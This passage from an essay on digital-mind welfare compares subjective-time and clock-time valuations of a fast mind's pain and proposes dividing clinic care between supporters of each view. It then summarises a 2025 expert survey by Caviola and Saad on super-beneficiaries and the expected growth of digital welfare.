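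The result also depends on the choice of unit. The calculation above assumes that a minute of human pain has the same value on both views. Suppose that we instead give one clock minute of the fast mind's pain a value of 1 on both views. A minute of human pain is then worth 0.001 if subjective time counts and 1 if clock time counts. With the same 10% credence, its expected value is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9001

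The fast mind's minute is now worth only 1.11 human minutes instead of 100.9. Humans may find it natural to start from human pain because they know it, but a fast emulation could just as naturally start from its own pain and get the other answer.

One way to avoid adding up values across the two views is to give supporters of each view control over a share of resources. Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of care to divide between fast minds and humans with equally bad pain. Supporters of subjective time would control ten hours and give them all to the fast minds, while supporters of clock time would divide the other 90 equally between the two groups. Fast minds would get 55 hours and humans 45, whatever the value of *k*. This protects humans from losing all their care when *k* is very large, but if subjective time does count, it leaves a great deal of pain untreated.

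### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found many of the participants through professional networks and groups that study digital minds, which is one reason the sample is probably biased.

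Participants answered the question about super-beneficiaries on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much to total digital welfare ten years later, and the median estimate was 7.5%. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. If each super-beneficiary had exactly 1,000 times the capacity of an ordinary digital mind, super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5% of the total if they were about one in 12,000 digital minds, and half if they were one in 1,000.

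Some participants thought ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, or that companies would have little reason to build such minds. The objection about companies is weaker for speed than for intense pleasure, since customers already pay extra for faster AI. Others expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether it makes sense to say that one mind has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another, a doubt that would also undermine the expected-value calculation. On the other side, some mentioned the extra experience that faster hardware would allow.

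Participants expected digital minds as a group to matter much sooner. Their median estimates suggested that all digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. The median participant also gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently demanding civil rights within ten years. If these forecasts are right, lawmakers may have to decide how to count copies before they decide how to count subjective years.
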